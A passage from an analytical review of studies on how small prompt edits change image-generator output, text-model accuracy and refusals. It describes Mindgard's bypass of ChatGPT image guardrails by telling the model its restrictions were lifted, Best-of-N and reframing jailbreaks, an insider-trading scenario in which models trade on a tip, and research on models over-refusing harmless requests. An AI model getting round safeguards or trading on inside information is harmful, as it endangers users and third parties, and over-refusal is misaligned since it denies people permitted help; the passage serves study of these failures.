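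For each remaining edit, they generated pictures from the original and altered prompts and tested whether the altered prompt's pictures scored lower. They started with about 12 pictures per prompt and generated up to 59 if the result was unclear. They counted an edit as harmful if the drop was statistically significant at the 5% level, which probably produced a few false alarms. The test had a 70% chance of detecting a drop of half a standard deviation, so it also missed some modest effects.

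For one prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 random edits had no detectable effect. That prompt seems to have been more robust than average. For 36 randomly chosen prompts, Zhang and colleagues report the average number of edits the test settled at each stage except the last. These averages add up to about 103 harmful and 266 harmless edits per prompt. Assuming 400 edits per prompt, about 31 were still undecided before the last stage, so between 26% and 34% were harmful. The same calculation gives 27% to 37% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 28% to 35% for SDXL-Turbo, though prompts differed widely.

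Zhang and colleagues also calculate a minimum for the harmless share, with a stated level of confidence. In one example, they report that it is at least 80% after testing only 78 edits. That can't be right, because the formula requires natural logarithms and the paper's derivations treat them as base 10, which makes the margin of error too small. With natural logarithms, 78 edits would be too few even if all of them were harmless. The error doesn't affect the raw counts.

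Altering 20% of the words instead of 10% increased the number of harmful edits. Running the altered prompts through a spelling checker first generally reduced the damage, and a simple autocorrect program worked best of the three tools tested.

### Eight generators compared

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) covers a wider range of generators, including commercial ones. The researchers used language models to write harmless scene descriptions and then altered them. Some edits were small, such as spelling mistakes, wrong capitals and extra spaces. Others were larger, such as adding emojis, hashtags or off-topic text, or translating words into Chinese, and a reader might not treat all of those versions as the same request as the original.

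The measure was again based on CLIPScore:

robustness score = 100% × (1 − |score before − score after| ÷ score before)

A score of 100% means no change. (The paper says at one point that a higher score means greater sensitivity, but its own formula and results show the opposite.)

| Generator | CLIPScore before | CLIPScore after | Change | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolors | 32.62 | 32.18 | −0.44 | 94.77% |
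| FLUX 1.1 Pro | 32.05 | 32.00 | −0.05 | 94.73% |
| HunyuanDiT | 33.32 | 33.05 | −0.27 | 94.44% |
| DALL·E 3 | 32.97 | 33.16 | +0.19 | 94.42% |
| CogView-3-Plus | 32.77 | 32.86 | +0.09 | 94.34% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 33.44 | 32.58 | −0.86 | 94.03% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 32.56 | 31.87 | −0.69 | 93.48% |
| Playground v2.5 | 33.64 | 32.27 | −1.37 | 92.98% |

The average scores and robustness scores seem to disagree. FLUX's average score fell by only 0.05, which would give a robustness score of 99.8% if the researchers had applied the formula to the averages. They must have applied it to each prompt separately and averaged the results. The score for a typical prompt therefore moved by 5% to 7%, or roughly two points, but some scores rose while others fell, and in FLUX the increases and decreases almost cancelled out.

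Harmful edits should mostly push scores down. Movement in both directions looks more like the normal variation between images made from the same prompt with different seeds. The researchers do not report how much scores differ between two runs of the same unaltered prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 5% to 7% comes from the edits. The average drop, which was at most 4%, is a better guide. Gao and colleagues' typo search produced average drops of 16% to 22%, although part of that gap may come from the different generators.

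Even a drop of a few per cent needs some caution, because CLIPScore is unstable. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that slight alterations to finished images changed their CLIPScore by 0.74 on average and by as much as 7.30. Changing the seeds could also reverse the CLIPScore ranking of two generators, even in a test with 1,000 prompts.

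DALL·E 3 did slightly better with the altered prompts. Its prompt rewriting may have repaired some of the mistakes, but nobody tested that. The ranking means little, because less than two percentage points separate the first generator from the last.

CLIPScore may also fail to reflect some real effects. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* cites research in which replacing the letter "o" with a nearly identical character from another language shifted pictures towards stereotypes of the region where people use that character. Such pictures could still match the prompt well, so the average CLIPScore might barely change.

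There is less evidence on the newest generators. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) gives rules of thumb for how OpenAI's GPT-Image responds to prompt edits. One is that rewording a detail without adding anything is unlikely to change the picture meaningfully.

Typos still cause errors when the user wants them to appear in the image. *Imag-Eval* (2026) reports on prompts that specify text for the picture, such as the words on a sign. When that text contained deliberate typos, the lettering usually matched the request much less closely. In 30% of the failures, the generator made a different spelling mistake from the one in the prompt.

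### A viral prompt with a word or two changed

These tests measured how well pictures fitted harmless prompts, but a 2026 case concerned guardrails. In early May, Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, examined a widely shared prompt that made ChatGPT produce uncanny pictures. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, published in July, changing "just a word or two" in the prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images.

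The BBC reported the case in June, and Capital FM ran the same article as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believed that OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily bypassed the block. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt". Mindgard told the BBC that further small changes to the prompt still worked, and in July it wrote that a follow-up audit had found the same.

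Mindgard had meanwhile tried the prompt on other image generators, and on June 11 it found that Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, also produced sexual and violent images. It reported this the next day, again received an automated reply, and published the finding on July 14.

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios journalists tried the prompt. Mindgard responded that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and it supplied a video of the prompt working on Grok a few days earlier. Both accounts could be true, because a prompt that worked on one attempt in twenty would still fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. SpaceXAI, which did not respond to Axios, might also have changed something between the two tests.

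### Was it still the same request?

Mindgard's edit changed only a few characters, but it probably changed the prompt's meaning. Mindgard says it told the model in the prompt that its guardrails had been lifted and that it could generate without restriction. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) adds that the wording suggested to ChatGPT that graphic material was involved. A person would be unlikely to read the two versions as the same request. The edit therefore belongs with those that add meaning, like putting "friendly" before "cat", and is poor evidence that a trivial change can defeat a guardrail.

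Mindgard replied that it never requested violent or sexual content. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, called the prompt "a perfectly innocent-looking instruction" and stressed that ChatGPT had chosen the subjects. This is a fair point about the guardrails, because an open-ended prompt leaves the generator to fill in a subject, and a hint that anything is allowed makes some subjects more likely. The images still reached the researchers, so OpenAI's check of the finished picture failed, as did its check of the prompt.

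Mindgard sells this kind of security testing, and its July post recommends that organisations pay for it, so it benefits from alarming results. There is still good reason to believe the basic finding, because the BBC saw how the researchers had prompted ChatGPT and viewed some of the images, and OpenAI responded by adding safeguards. The only evidence that later variations still worked is Mindgard's own account. Mindgard also guessed that OpenAI had merely added "a pretty simple classifier", but it can't see how OpenAI's system works inside.

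Neither Mindgard's July post nor the three news reports give the number of attempts, the share that succeeded, or the results of the original viral prompt over the same number of attempts. Without a comparison with the original prompt, nobody can tell how much the changed words contributed.

The gap matters even more for Grok, which produced sexual images without special wording. Malwarebytes mentions an earlier test by reporters in which Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 in a second round five days later. SpaceXAI warns in its terms that the output may be sexual or violent, depending on the prompt. If Grok often produces such images anyway, getting one from an altered prompt is weak evidence that the alteration caused it.

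### What OpenAI's unsafe-image rates measure

OpenAI does publish rates. For its system card on ChatGPT Images 2.5, it ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images through its whole safety system, then sorted the results into safe images, blocks, and unsafe images that would have reached the user. Sunburst and Flare are the two versions of Images 2.5.

| Result | 2.5 Sunburst | 2.5 Flare | Images 2.0 |
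|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 77.0% | 79.4% | 75.2% |
| Blocked | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe image shown, all prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Unsafe image shown, sexual prompts | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Unsafe image shown, violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Unsafe image shown, "other", including jailbreak attempts | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

Some of these percentages represent very few images. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean Sunburst produced one unsafe image, Flare two and Images 2.0 four. The percentages for violence are consistent with 467 prompts, which would mean three unsafe images from Sunburst and nine each from Flare and Images 2.0. These small counts help explain why none of the differences in unsafe images shown is statistically significant, even where one rate is four times another.

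The safeguards also worked differently for violent and sexual prompts. With Sunburst, 83% of the violent prompts led to a safe picture, compared with 10% of the sexual ones, and the system blocked nearly all the rest. Protection against sexual images therefore depends much more on the checks around the generator than protection against violent images does.

The 1.09% for Sunburst applies to deliberately difficult prompts, so the share among ordinary requests should be far lower. As a share of unsafe images, the safeguards missed more. They missed nearly 5% (1.09 out of every 22.99) if every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced an unsafe image, and a larger share if some would not have.

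None of these rates measures sensitivity to wording, because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts and did not report results for pairs that differ only by a small edit. A fixed set also cannot show how well a system withstands someone who changes a prompt after OpenAI responds, as Mindgard did. A rate of about 1% is therefore compatible with Mindgard's finding. The news reports name ChatGPT's language model, GPT-5.4, but not the image generator, so the case may not have involved Images 2.5.

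### Capitals and commas on image guardrails

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether letter case or commas affect an image generator's guardrails. The closest work is Tran and Rossetto's study of CLIP image search, which involved no guardrail.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* tests small prompt changes and safety separately. Its robustness test made small edits to harmless prompts, such as capitalizing words incorrectly. Its safety test used prompts for disallowed images and measured the share of resulting pictures that were acceptable, which ranged from 94% for DALL·E 3 to 47% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The study deliberately left out prompts reworded to get past safeguards, because it focused on typical use. Rerunning the safety prompts over many seeds, with only the capitals or commas changed, would show how much such edits affect the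 share of acceptable pictures.

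## How much do small changes alter a text model's ordinary answers?

Text models are easier to test than image generators because many questions have a known correct answer. Researchers can edit prompts slightly, run them again, and measure the change in accuracy (the share of correct answers) and the flip rate (the share of answers that change).

The share of answers that change can be much larger than the change in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and adding a comma turns 30 right answers wrong and 28 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but at least 58 answers have changed. Some of the disagreement about how sensitive models are comes from reporting only one of these measures.

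### Prompt formats in 2023

The early results looked alarming. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, studied prompts that contain worked examples with labelled parts, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". They varied only the capitals in the labels, the punctuation and spaces around them, and the numbering of options. For each of 53 classification tasks, they tried 10 random formats and calculated the spread:

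spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The median spread was 7.5 points across several open models, and the largest was 76 points, in Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. In a wider search of 320 formats, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Changing the format sometimes reversed which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

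Spread is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, so it grows as researchers try more formats, and it overstates what one edit usually does. Sclar and colleagues also measured single edits, such as removing one space. Between 11% and 24% of these edits changed accuracy by at least five points, depending on how the researchers scored the answers.

Punctuation had a more predictable effect than capitals. In LLaMA-2-7B, the choice of punctuation between a label and its text made a clear difference by itself in 22% of tasks, while the choice of capitals never did. Capitals could still affect accuracy, but the direction varied. Changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61% to 71% in one task, and changing them to capitals raised it from 37% to 44% in another. The effect of spaces also varied. Adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 8% to 64%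 in one task, and removing it raised accuracy from 42% to 62% in another. The researchers picked these examples to show large effects, so they are not typical.

### One added space

In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) measured how many individual answers changed, as well as accuracy. They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 items from each of 11 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or judging grammar. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of the 11,000 answers, or about 5%.

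Accuracy hardly changed, going from 78.6% with the original prompt to 78.5% with a space at the start and 78.4% with a space at the end. A drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 22 correct answers, so nearly all the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Rewording the question as a command generally changed more predictions than the other minor edits, but GPT-3.5's accuracy was still 78.3%.

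Chance may account for some of the 500 changes. Salinas and Morstatter set the temperature to 0 to make the output deterministic, but the Feynman test showed that this does not guarantee identical answers.

How difficult people find a question was a poor predictor of whether a model's answer would change. In a task on toxic comments, at least 100 people had labelled each comment, so the researchers could check whether GPT-3.5's answers changed most where people disagreed. For minor edits the correlation was only 0.12, and for the smallest Llama 2 model it was negative.

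### Typos, case and punctuation in newer models

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026), an audit from November 2026, gives cleaner figures for several kinds of edit. It tested decision models, which read a text and a question with a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. Companies use them to route requests and moderate content. Repeating the same request gave exactly the same output, so chance cannot explain the answers that changed after an edit.

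The test used 450 inputs from three tasks. Two tasks involved deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the third involved judging the urgency of invented medical notes. One edit put typos in 20% of the longer content words but left words such as "not" and "never" unchanged. Another removed both capitals and punctuation.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, original text | Flips, typos | Accuracy change, typos | Flips, no capitals or punctuation | Accuracy change, no capitals or punctuation |
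|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 0.4 billion | 77.6% | 7.8% | −4.9 | 0.9% | −0.9 |
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 73.6% | 16.0% | −9.8 | 5.6% | +0.4 |
| d1-3B | 3 billion | 92.4% | 13.6% | −11.3 | 4.9% | −4.0 |
| Tev1-4B | 4 billion | 94.7% | 8.0% | −3.3 | 4.2% | −2.9 |
| Nimble-9B | 9 billion | 95.6% | 6.0% | −3.8 | 3.8% | −2.9 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 9 billion | 91.3% | 10.4% | −7.8 | 4.0% | −1.8 |

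Among four of the six models, flips fell steadily with size, from 16.0% to 6.0%. The other two don't fit Delaunay's conclusion that resistance to typos improves steadily with size. Laya-421M, the smallest, had fewer flips than Clef-Flash-9B, which is more than 20 times as large. The best evidence for an effect of size comes from the two Tev1 models, which are from the same developer and model family. The larger one had half as many flips as the smaller.

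Typos flipped more answers than missing capitals and punctuation in every model, but their effect depended on the number of typos and the task. Typos in 20% of content words can make a rare term unreadable even to a person. In Tev1-0.8B, typos in 5% of content words flipped at most 2% of answers in any task. At the 20% level, they flipped 28% of that model's answers about sentence pairs built to mislead, but only 3% of its answers about medical notes, which often contain several clues to the same conclusion. Unusually, removing capitals and punctuation from the notes flipped more answers (11%) than typos did.

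The table also shows that accuracy can hide flips when a model makes many errors, because an edit may correct some of them by accident. Tev1-0.8B gets many answers wrong, and its accuracy rose slightly even though 5.6% of its answers flipped. Nimble-9B makes few errors, and removing capitals and punctuation flipped 3.8% of its answers and lowered its accuracy by 2.9 points.

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that makes 68 kinds of edit to a prompt, and previews results from a study that uses it. Replacing words with ones that people often confuse, such as "their" with "there", changed about 50 answers in each model but left accuracy almost unchanged. The paper also lists 12 science questions that a model answered correctly until an ordinary slip, such as a typo or a doubled space, made it choose a wrong option. The answer options stayed the same, and a separate language model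 judged that each edited question had kept its meaning.

Those 12 cases show that harmless-looking edits can cause errors, but not how often, because they were selected for the paper. The paper evaluates the tool and leaves the full results for models to a later paper. Edits called "meaning-preserving" may also change the meaning. In a small trial on six texts, the judge accepted all the layout changes as preserving meaning, but only 74% of the word-level edits, which include typos and synonyms. Some answers that changed after a word-level edit may therefore be correct responses to a different question.

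### One extra word

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond to an added word that is irrelevant to the answer. They took 900 questions on science, arithmetic and academic subjects, and added one word to the end of each. The word was polite ("please"), unrelated ("banana"), or mildly to severely offensive.

The model had to answer in a single token in the main test but could answer freely in a second test. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the single-token result first.

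| Model | Polite word | Unrelated word | Severely offensive word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | −1.4 / −0.4 | −4.4 / −1.6 | −2.7 / −0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.9 / +1.0 | −13.2 / −1.7 | −12.1 / −1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −4.6 / +2.2 | −8.7 / −2.3 | −8.8 / −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.2 / −0.7 | −6.5 / −0.3 | −3.9 / −1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.6 / +0.4 | −3.4 / −3.9 | −3.1 / −0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.7 / −0.1 | −1.1 / −0.2 | +0.7 / −1.6 |
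| Llama 3 8B | −4.1 / −1.1 | −3.6 / −0.8 | −2.6 / −0.2 |

When models answered with a single token, an unrelated word in the prompt reduced accuracy in all seven, although the drop in Llama 3.2 1B was not statistically significant. In most models, "banana" lowered accuracy about as much as an insult did, or more, so tone was not the main problem. Politeness didn't help either, since neither of the two small gains was statistically significant.

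Most of the effect disappeared with free answers, which are closer to ordinary use than the single-token answers the paper emphasizes. Across all five kinds of word, 24 of the 35 comparisons were significant with single-token answers, but only 4 were with free answers. Chance alone would produce about one or two.

An extra word lowered Gemini's overall accuracy by 13 points when it had to answer in one token, but by less than two points when it could answer freely. About three quarters of the 13-point loss came from the arithmetic problems, where accuracy fell from 82% to 53%. Those problems take several steps, and an extra word may do more harm when the model has no room to write them out.

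### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Scoring can also make a model look more sensitive to prompt changes than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring explains much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies. Automatic scoring often accepts only one exact form of an answer, so it marks "Paris, France" wrong if the key has "Paris". Another common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignores what it would write. If a prompt change makes the model word its answer differently, either method can record an error even though the answer is still right.

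The researchers wrote 12 versions of the instructions for each of six benchmarks, varying the wording and the answer format but not the spelling. They ran seven models and scored the results twice, first with the usual automatic methods and then with a language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

For Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range in this case as 17 points, probably a misprint for 1.7, since 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't span even 3 points.) The ranking of models also became stable. Among the four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

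When the researchers scored mathematics problems with software that recognizes equivalent expressions, accuracy varied about as little as it did with the judge. People who checked a sample of answers largely agreed with the judge, and a second judge from another company gave similar results on the science questions.

This is a serious objection to the largest figures from 2023. Sclar and colleagues used both exact matching and option probabilities, and the choice between them more than halved the share of single edits with a large effect. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models trained to follow instructions, so their results can't show how much of the 2023 spread in older models was real.

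Their own human check also shows that some sensitivity remains. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 versions of the instructions. Only 73% of the questions were always marked right or always marked wrong. The share was 88% for short factual questions and 52% for GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

This is a strict test because each answer has twelve chances to change. The agreement figures can also be used to estimate the effect of a single change of instructions. The researchers report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When every answer is either right or wrong, a kappa of 0.81 means two randomly chosen versions give different results on at most about 9% of questions. For GPQA-Diamond, the limit is about 16%.

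Hua and colleagues read the same data as evidence that prompt templates have "minimal impact" on correctness. That is reasonable for average accuracy, which is what matters when comparing models, but harder to accept for someone who needs one particular answer to be right. The count also leaves out cases where one wrong answer replaced another.

### People react to wording too

Some sensitivity to wording is reasonable, and comparing models with people helps to show how much is reasonable. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, asked people and five open models to rate how offensive a text was or choose the emotion it expressed, and varied the instructions in the same ways for both. These tasks have no single correct answer, so the researchers compared the distributions of labels. For each text and version of the instructions, they collected 100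 responses from each model and ten from people.

Both groups changed their answers when the available labels changed, for example to synonyms or a finer scale. Because people also answer differently after such changes, a test that counts every difference in a model's answers as a fault will overstate the problem.

Typos in the instructions and a reversed order of labels affected people less than they affected the models. A person who reads "How do you raet this text?" corrects the typo and answers the intended question. The comparison may slightly favour people, because the researchers chose some of the edits for the human test precisely because they had changed the models' answers most. Still, the result supports treating typos separately from changes in wording.

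### From ordinary answers to guardrails

None of these experiments measured whether an edit gets a disallowed request past a guardrail. Delaunay's audit came closest because it also used decision models to detect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to hijack a model. But its tests with typos and missing punctuation did not include that task. Shimgekar and colleagues found that models refused at most about 2% of their questions, but the questions were harmless, so this result does not show how models handle requests they should refuse.

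The results suggest that if an edit flips a few per cent of ordinary answers, it could also flip some model refusals and classifier verdicts, because all three come from the same kind of calculation. The rate could be much lower for plainly forbidden requests. Typos rarely changed Tev1-0.8B's judgement of medical notes with several clues, and small edits may likewise rarely change the decision on a request whose harmful purpose is clear from many of its words. The rate could be higher for borderline requests where the decision depends on a single word.

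Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a small edit affects a guardrail, because corrected errors can hide new ones. If an edit lets one harmful request through and stops the guardrail from wrongly blocking a harmless one, accuracy stays the same. A useful test has to report the two kinds of change separately.

Someone trying to get past a guardrail can also make several attempts and keep the one that works. Sclar and colleagues point out that research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, shares a technical problem with their own work, that of finding the prompt on which a model performs worst. Hua and colleagues found that switching between two versions of the instructions changed the result for at most about 9% of questions, but 27% of questions had a different result under at least one of the 12 versions. This suggests how much repeated attempts can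 matter.

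## How much do small changes alter whether a model refuses?

Rewording a prompt can make a model carry out a harmful request it would otherwise have refused, or refuse a harmless one it would otherwise have answered. In small open models, a single word can shift refusal rates by tens of percentage points. Some larger models never broke the law in one version of a scenario but broke it in more than 80% of runs in another, while others made the same decision in every version.

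### Harmful requests in new wording

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) measured how stable refusals were in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Heverin first checked that the model refused each base prompt, which requested forbidden material such as malicious software. He then ran 25 altered versions of each base prompt and sorted the replies by hand. A reply that declined but still included information useful for misuse counted as partial compliance.

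The five kinds of edit reframed the request and did not target letter case or punctuation. For example, if someone made a harmless request for a story about a cat and an otter, an edit could give the model the role of a children's author, change the amount of detail, add a limit such as keeping the story general, make the request hypothetical, or ask about such stories in the abstract.

In this table, a failure is any partial or full compliance.

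| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered prompts tested | 1,625 | 1,649 |
| Refusal | 95.6% | 94.7% |
| Partial compliance | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Full compliance | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Base prompts with at least one failure | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Failure rate, ransom notes | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| Failure rate, programs that record keystrokes | 6.7% | 9.3% |
| Failure rate, malware code | 0% | 0% |
| Failure rate, other or mixed requests | 4.4% | 5.1% |

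The failures clustered in a minority of requests. GPT-4o's 71 failures came from 18 of its 65 base prompts, whereas about 44 would have had at least one failure if the failures had fallen at random. Roughly one in six altered versions of those 18 prompts got through, and the proportion for GPT-4.1 was almost the same. The average failure rate of 4% or 5% therefore describes individual requests poorly, because most never failed and some failed fairly often.

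The content of the request mattered more than the kind of edit, which had a statistically significant but weak effect. Some content groups may be tiny, though. The percentages for ransom notes are consistent with 4 and 6 failures in 25 runs, so that category could contain only one base prompt.

It is hard to tell how many of these failures the edits caused, because Heverin reports no repeated runs of the unaltered prompts, and a model that refuses a prompt once may comply on another attempt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision at least once on 32% of 876 harmful prompts when the researchers varied only the seed and the temperature. The share of unstable prompts in Heverin's test was about the same.

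Some of the edits also changed what was being requested. A person would probably see a request for a general description of something as different from a request for the thing itself, and a model may be right to treat the two differently. The study can't show changes from compliance to refusal, because the model had refused every base prompt.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025), leading models of the time eventually complied with most test requests after many random surface variations, including changes to letter case.

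### One insider-trading scenario in many versions

Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* belongs to a series of experiments on a scenario that Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn published in November 2023. A model plays a trading agent at a company in danger of bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy about trades on inside information. Nobody orders the model to break the law, so the test measures whether it chooses not to use the tip, which is related to refusing a request but not the same.

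In an earlier experiment, Aithos wrote 36 variants of the scenario and ran each one 300 times on seven models. Some variants changed only the name of a person or company, or the punctuation and formatting. Others changed the wording and grammar of some sentences or rewrote the whole text. The researchers compared violation rates, meaning the share of runs in which a model did what it should have refused to do, in this case trading on the tip.

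Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B consistently declined to trade on the tip. The other four models, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B, often did, and their violation rates depended heavily on the version of the prompt. Three went from 0% with one version to between 70% and 88% with another. Changes to wording and grammar had the largest effect, but formatting changes also made a significant difference in all four.

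The company's name also affected how often Llama 3.3 traded on the tip. It did so in 43% of runs at "Meridian Partners", 53% at "Granite Capital", 77% at "WhiteStone Inc" and 88% at "Phoenix Asset Management". With 300 runs per name, chance would usually move a rate by only two or three points. Aithos also repeated the original scenario six times, with 300 runs each time, and the results varied far less than they did between variants.

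The name changes are clearer evidence than the full rewrites, because some rewrites may also have changed how strong the temptation was. In one, a stock that "will skyrocket" became one that "should jump significantly". The range from 0% to 88% overstates the typical effect of a single edit, as do the spreads that Sclar and colleagues reported.

### Did newer models learn the rule or the test?

For the follow-up, Aithos wrote 200 new variants of the published prompt: 50 much shorter, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. It sent each variant to every model 100 times. The models fell into four groups.

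| Models | How the violation rate varied |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Zero for every class of variant |
| Llama 2 | Higher for longer prompts, with no special effect from the published one |
| Mistral, Mistral 3, Claude Haiku 3, Qwen 2 | Highest for the published prompt and variants of similar length |
| Qwen 3, Llama 3.3 | Near zero for much shorter variants, but about 31% (Qwen 3) and over 85% (Llama 3.3) for the published prompt |

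Aithos attributes the difference between Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 to a change between model generations. Its researchers argue that older models rely partly on surface features such as length and phrasing, whereas newer ones treat insider trading as forbidden however the prompt describes it.

Claude Sonnet 4's results fit this explanation, with no violations in about 20,000 runs. But Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 were more sensitive to wording than any of the older models, even though Qwen 3 came out within weeks of Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 less than six months before it. Age therefore can't be the whole explanation, and differences in how developers train their models probably matter at least as much.

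A violation rate of zero also doesn't show how a model decides whether to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 may have learned a general rule, or it may be so likely to refuse in this situation that no edit comes close to changing the result. A test of this size would still find no violations if an edit raised their probability from one in a billion to one in a million.

Familiarity with the scenario could also explain the stability. The text had been public since 2023, so a later model could have learned in training not to act on the tip in this particular story. Changing the wording would not remove that familiarity, because all 200 variants have the same plot. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need an unpublished scenario about a different kind of wrongdoing.

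Aithos suspects that familiarity had the opposite effect on Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. Their training data is more recent than the scenario, so they may have been trained on descriptions of an AI trading on inside information and learned to imitate them. Scheurer and colleagues included a marker string to help keep their scenario out of training data, but some developers may not filter for it.

The older models are evidence against this. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst near the published wording, although according to Aithos its training data predates the scenario. Aithos suggests that the wording is unusually good at producing violations. That could explain the newer models' results too. Researchers tend to publish test prompts that produce bad behaviour, so rewrites of a published prompt are likely to work less well. The much shorter variants must also leave out some details, possibly including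 some of the pressure on the model.

The follow-up therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. Results from a single published prompt can greatly overstate or understate how a model behaves with other versions of the same scenario, whether or not the model has seen that prompt.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

Wording can also make a model refuse a harmless request. For example, a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program contains a violent word, but the user only wants to close the program.

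Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much single words contribute to such refusals. They tested eight open models from four families, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and ran each prompt at least ten times. They started with harmless prompts that sound risky and that the model often refused. In each, they replaced one word with a synonym that had no harmful associations, much like changing "kill" to "stop" in the question about the frozen program.

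The replacement lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. As a check, the researchers also replaced a word they expected to have no influence, and refusal rates changed by at most 2 points, so neither chance nor simply editing the prompt can explain the larger drops. But the researchers used the model's internal activity to choose which word to replace, so replacing a random word with a synonym would usually have a smaller effect.

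Adding an alarming word had the opposite effect. The researchers took 130 harmful requests that all eight models had answered and added one unrelated word to the end of each, such as the name of a weapon or a crime. Refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. In a separate conversation, they asked one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, which word didn't belong. Even on prompts where it could nearly always identify the added word, refusals had risen by 33 points.

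Adding a single word can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues took 20 such requests that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time and added one of the ten words with the strongest effect on the model's internal activity. The refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. The ten words were extreme cases from a list of 71,583, and most of the strongest words on the list were sexual terms, slurs or words for violent crimes.

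When the model refused, it nearly always responded to the added word as part of the request. A person might also wonder what the user wanted after reading an ordinary question that ended in a slur. If swapping a word for a synonym changes whether the model refuses, that is better evidence of oversensitivity, because the request stays the same.

To find out how a word has this effect, the researchers compared the model's vectors just before it began its reply:

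shift = vector with an alarming word added − vector with a neutral word added

Researchers paired 24 alarming words with neutral ones and tried each pair on 96 prompts. For 21 of the 24 words, swapping in the alarming word shifted the models' vectors in nearly the same direction on average, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 to the overall average shift. They then added 1.5 times each model's average shift to its vectors without changing the prompt. Refusals rose by 4 to 39 points, while random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the shift itself causes refusals.

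People are not good at guessing which words change how often a model refuses. The researchers chose 24 words they expected would make Qwen3.5-4B refuse less, including words about education, defence and containment. No group clearly reduced refusals, and the containment words raised them by 7.5 points.

The effect of a given word also varied between models. When the researchers ranked words by the size of the shift, the other seven models' rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at between 0.36 and 0.76. A list of words that make one model more likely to refuse would therefore be only a rough guide to another. Changing one word can also make these models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

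### Harmless paraphrases

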